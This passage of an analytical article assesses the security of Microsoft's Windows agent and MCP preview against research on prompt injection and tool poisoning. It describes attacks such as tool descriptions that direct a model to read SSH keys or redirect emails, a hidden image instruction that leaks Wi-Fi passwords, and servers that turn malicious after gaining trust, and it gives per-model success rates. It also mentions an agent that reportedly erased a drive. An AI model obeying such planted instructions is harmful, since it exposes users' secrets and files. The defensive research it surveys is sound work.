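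Microsoft's emphasis has moved away from the registry and the proxy. Its June post on agent security mentioned neither. By October, *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the company's main page for developers of local agents, was about MXC and ways to identify and manage agents. It offered developers containers for tool calls, filters on file and network access, and human confirmation for sensitive actions, but did not mention the registry or the proxy.

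Microsoft may still be developing the registry and proxy, or it may have moved some of their functions to MXC, whose session isolation closely resembles the preview's agent sessions. As of December 2026, Microsoft has released a way to confine agents. The latest dated evidence on the registry and proxy, from March, shows they were in preview then.

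## What experiments and outside critics say about the protection

Origin explained how the Windows preview worked but did not attack it. A search of research preprints found no attack test of the preview, although a company could have run one privately or posted results elsewhere. The closest study it found is *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), which covers four kinds of tool poisoning against seven MCP clients, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop for Windows, but does not cover Microsoft's registry or proxy.

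Experiments on other systems are only indirect evidence about Windows. They can show how often models obey hidden instructions and which attacks a type of barrier stops, but not how well Microsoft built its own barriers.

### How often models follow hidden instructions

Invariant Labs had demonstrated tool poisoning with a few tools of its own. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested it in *MCPTox* with 1,348 cases built on 45 real MCP servers. In each case, they added one poisoned tool to the list a model received, then gave the model a harmless request. One poisoned tool's description presented it as a security check and told the model to read the user's SSH key before any file operation. If the user then asked the model to create a file, a manipulated model read the key with the server's legitimate file-reading tool, without ever calling the poisoned one.

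The attacks succeeded in an average of 36.5% of valid responses across 20 model settings. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. More capable models were often easier to manipulate, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' skill at following instructions. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers counted the calls that a model requested, without a consent dialog or sandbox that could have blocked them.

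As with Invariant's shadowing attack, neither fixed descriptions nor isolation of the poisoned server would stop this attack. Containment in Windows would have kept the file server from accessing the SSH key, but not a file in an approved folder. In other test cases, the description contained an instruction to change the recipient of an email, and the Windows consent dialog would not have shown the new address.

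Newer models still fall for hidden instructions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built more than 50 simulated environments, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and connected agents to them through MCP. An automated attacker planted instructions in tool descriptions, in data such as emails, and in skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can load. The agents then worked on 1,998 tasks in which the user's request was legitimate but an outsider had planted a harmful goal. The outsider succeeded at these rates:

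| Agent and model | All 14 domains | Windows domain |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 13.9% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 5.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 10.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 7.7% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 2.1% |

An agent could resist attacks without being much less useful. With no attack under way, Claude Code completed 80.8% of ordinary tasks, while the far more vulnerable Google agent completed 87.0%.

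The figures in the Windows column come from a Windows 11 virtual machine with the researchers' own tools and without Microsoft's registry or proxy, so Microsoft's design cannot explain why they are low. In one attack, text hidden in an image led the agent to send the PC's saved Wi-Fi passwords to the attacker. The percentages also don't measure the odds that any one malicious email will work. The researchers kept attacks that had already succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.1, which raises the rates, but did not tune them to each of the other agents, which may lower the rates.

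Chen and colleagues also found that instructions in tool descriptions and skills worked more often than instructions in the data an agent handled. This makes it more serious that the Windows preview did not require any review of tool descriptions.

### Tests of comparable defences

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes the tested system most similar to Weston's plan for isolating servers. The developer lists the capabilities a server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves specifics, such as one folder or one web address, and AgentBound runs the server in a container that blocks everything else.

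The researchers first wrote a server that tried to steal an SSH key. With no restrictions, it succeeded. With its network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it anywhere. With full restrictions, it could not read the key. The Windows preview also prevented servers from accessing the key, but had no documented equivalent of the network block.

They then tried 14 other servers with known attacks or flaws. The container stopped a maps server that secretly replaced Google's address with an attacker's, because the user had approved only Google's. It could not stop a clock server whose description included instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. It also could not stop an SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, because the server needed the database for its normal work. The attacks that got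 through either stayed within the permissions granted or did not target files, networks or other system resources. The poisoned quotation described earlier would get through in the same way.

Containers caused little delay, adding roughly 150 to 400 milliseconds when a server started and less than a millisecond to common operations after that. Bühler and colleagues didn't measure how often the limits interfered with legitimate work, but their experiment with automatic permission lists suggests that this would happen occasionally. The generated lists for 48 servers left out 23 capabilities that people had included in theirs, and each omission could block a useful function until somebody noticed. A tester granted all the permissions in the security tests, so the results don't show how ordinary users would choose.

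The same lists show that a bare declaration of privileges reveals little. Among 296 popular servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both, the same access a server needs to steal documents. AgentBound can limit access to specific addresses and folders, which is finer control than the Windows preview offered.

*TrustShiftProbe* (2026) is more relevant to the proxy. It tested six agents against servers that behave honestly until they have gained trust, then turn malicious, as postmark-mcp did. It also tested SHIELD, a monitor that watches the messages between client and server, where the Windows proxy sits. SHIELD meaningfully reduced deceptive attacks. But when a server stopped doing its job, SHIELD could only detect the failure, not prevent it, which the researchers consider unavoidable for a monitor with no independent source of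 correct answers. The result supports Weston's choice of a central checkpoint, but only if the checkpoint examines what passes through it, and Origin described no rule in the preview that requires this.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) supports fixed tool definitions and, like Invariant Labs, recommends comparing hashes of tool descriptions to catch changes. The study also found that features of two existing agent frameworks reduced attacks without inspecting any text. Pydantic AI rejects tools with duplicate names, and AG2 limits which tool calls its executing component can carry out. Windows could enforce similar rules centrally. But attack success rates varied so much between models that the study recommends treating the choice of model as a security decision, and the Windows design leaves that choice to each agent's developer.

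The defences Weston put off until later look promising but incomplete. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models on 40 long tasks with 56 kinds of attack. Their agents used a command line instead of MCP, so the comparison with Windows is looser. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9% between models. On a subset where attacks succeeded especially often, the researchers compared two types of defence:

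- Guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen text for danger, left the success rate at about 44%.
- Stronger safety instructions in the agent's prompt reduced it from 58.2% to 14.3%, but the effect on useful work varied between models.

If Weston's "firewall plugins" are ordinary safety classifiers, these results suggest that many injections will get past them. Even the better defence let through about one attack in seven.

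### What the NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI recommend

The US National Security Agency and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published advice on MCP in 2026, but neither reviewed Microsoft's design. Comparing a design with such guidance can reveal which controls it lacks, but not how often attacks would succeed.

The NSA advises organizations to treat every tool execution as potentially high-risk and to isolate it at the operating-system level, for example with AppContainers, an existing Windows sandbox. The preview used separate user accounts instead, with a similar aim. The agency also wants a log of every tool call, with its exact arguments and the identities involved. The preview did log tool calls.

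The preview fell short of the NSA's advice in other respects. The agency recommends limiting connections that leave the organization to specific addresses, but contained Windows servers could use the internet freely. It also advises keeping tools for public data, such as weather reports, apart from tools for sensitive data, whereas Windows shared folder access among all of a host's servers. The NSA further recommends checking each tool's output for injected instructions before passing it on. It cautions that security proxies able to inspect MCP traffic are immature and may offer only partial protection, which would also apply to Microsoft's proxy if Microsoft added such checks.

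The NSA objects that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities without further user approval. The fixed tool list in Windows addresses part of this problem for packaged servers, but not for remote ones.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), whose contributors include staff of Google, IBM and Anthropic, recommends signed code, which Windows requires for packaged servers. It also recommends lists of approved servers with documented, regularly repeated security reviews, which the preview lacked. The paper further recommends sandboxing any server that reads files, runs commands or uses the network, and warns that ordinary containers are not a strong security boundary by themselves.

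The Coalition for Secure AI advises organizations to record which tool the model chose, with which arguments, and which prompt led to the choice. No control in the operating system can record all of this on its own. A proxy between client and server can log the call but has no access to the user's conversation, so the AI application has to supply the prompt. Without the prompt, an investigator of the tax return theft would find two normal calls and no sign of the poisoned quotation, unless the log also kept the text that the file tool returned.

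A more pessimistic analysis, *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026), sorts ten MCP risk categories from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, by who can fix them. Careful server developers can address about half with high or medium confidence. Two more depend on a gateway outside the server, which the Windows proxy could be. According to the analysis, there is a hard limit on protection against the remaining three because MCP mixes data and instructions in the same channel. Nobody has yet tested these reasoned judgements by attacking the controls, but they agree with the experiments, which found that the attacks that survive good isolation mostly work through the model.

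### The November 2025 warning and the reaction

Public criticism began with the announcement. DevClass predicted in May 2025 that developers and enterprises would be wary despite Microsoft's emphasis on security.

The reaction was stronger in November, when Microsoft updated its support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) as agent features reached Windows Insiders. The page warned of cross-prompt injection. Weston had listed the same threat in May, but this warning was for the people who would turn the features on. Microsoft told them to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", as Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* reported.

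HotHardware's *Microsoft Warns Windows 11 AI Agents May Hallucinate Or Even Install Malware* cited a user's report that Antigravity, a coding tool from Google, had erased an entire drive, and argued that similar failures would matter far more in an operating system on hundreds of millions of PCs. The report is weak evidence about Windows because it is one user's account of an accident with another company's product. A separate agent account should also prevent an agent from wiping the whole disk, but the agent could still get permission to write to Documents, Pictures and Desktop, where many people keep their most important files.

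Tom's Hardware wrote that Microsoft was not forcing the feature on users "(yet)", suggesting that the default could change. The setting was still off by default when Microsoft revised its page in December. Microsoft promised more security controls before general release, but did not promise that the features would remain optional.

Microsoft had already responded to such concerns in October, when *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) said that Copilot Actions, an agent that operates the user's applications, would be off by default and that agents would have their own standard accounts. According to Windows Latest (2025), Windows also prevents an agent's account from exceeding the permissions of the user who enabled it. Only an administrator can turn on the setting that enables these agents. This requirement is a real barrier on company PCs, where companies can also restrict connectors by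 policy, but it is weaker on a family PC because once one administrator turns the setting on, it applies to everyone who uses the machine.

The folder controls improved during the preview. At first, turning on the setting opened six standard folders to agents that needed them, and users could prevent this only by turning the setting off. In newer builds, Windows asks for consent and lets users choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. The choice still covers all six folders together.

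### Consent fatigue and Weston's reply

These choices protect users only if they read and understand the prompts. The Coalition for Secure AI lists consent fatigue as a threat, in which people who see too many requests get used to approving them, even dangerous ones. It argues that safety should not depend on the user alone. Organizations that cannot accept the risk should lock the setting that keeps confirmation prompts on, or have the server ask for confirmation.

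Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which asked for permission whenever a program needed administrator rights. According to BusinessGhana's copy of an article from The Verge, early prompts in the MCP demonstration reminded the reporter of UAC, whose interruptions became so annoying that Apple mocked them in advertisements. In remarks that AI News carried, Weston called Vista's prompts a mistake to avoid and said he expected a full set of controls that would "hit that sweet spot" between security and annoyance.

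If prompts are the main defence, it is hard to see how to balance security with convenience. Asking about every call would give users a chance to notice a changed email address, but after hundreds of prompts they might click without looking. Asking once is more convenient, but that approval then covers calls the user never imagined. The preview leaned towards convenience by letting users approve a whole server permanently.

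That choice also conflicts with Microsoft's stated principles. Microsoft says on the support page that carried the warning that users should approve all requests for their data and all actions taken, and that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". "Allow Always" for six folders meets none of those three criteria. Microsoft could reduce the conflict without adding prompts by setting narrower limits in advance, such as which addresses a server may contact, because those limits apply even when the user isn't paying attention.
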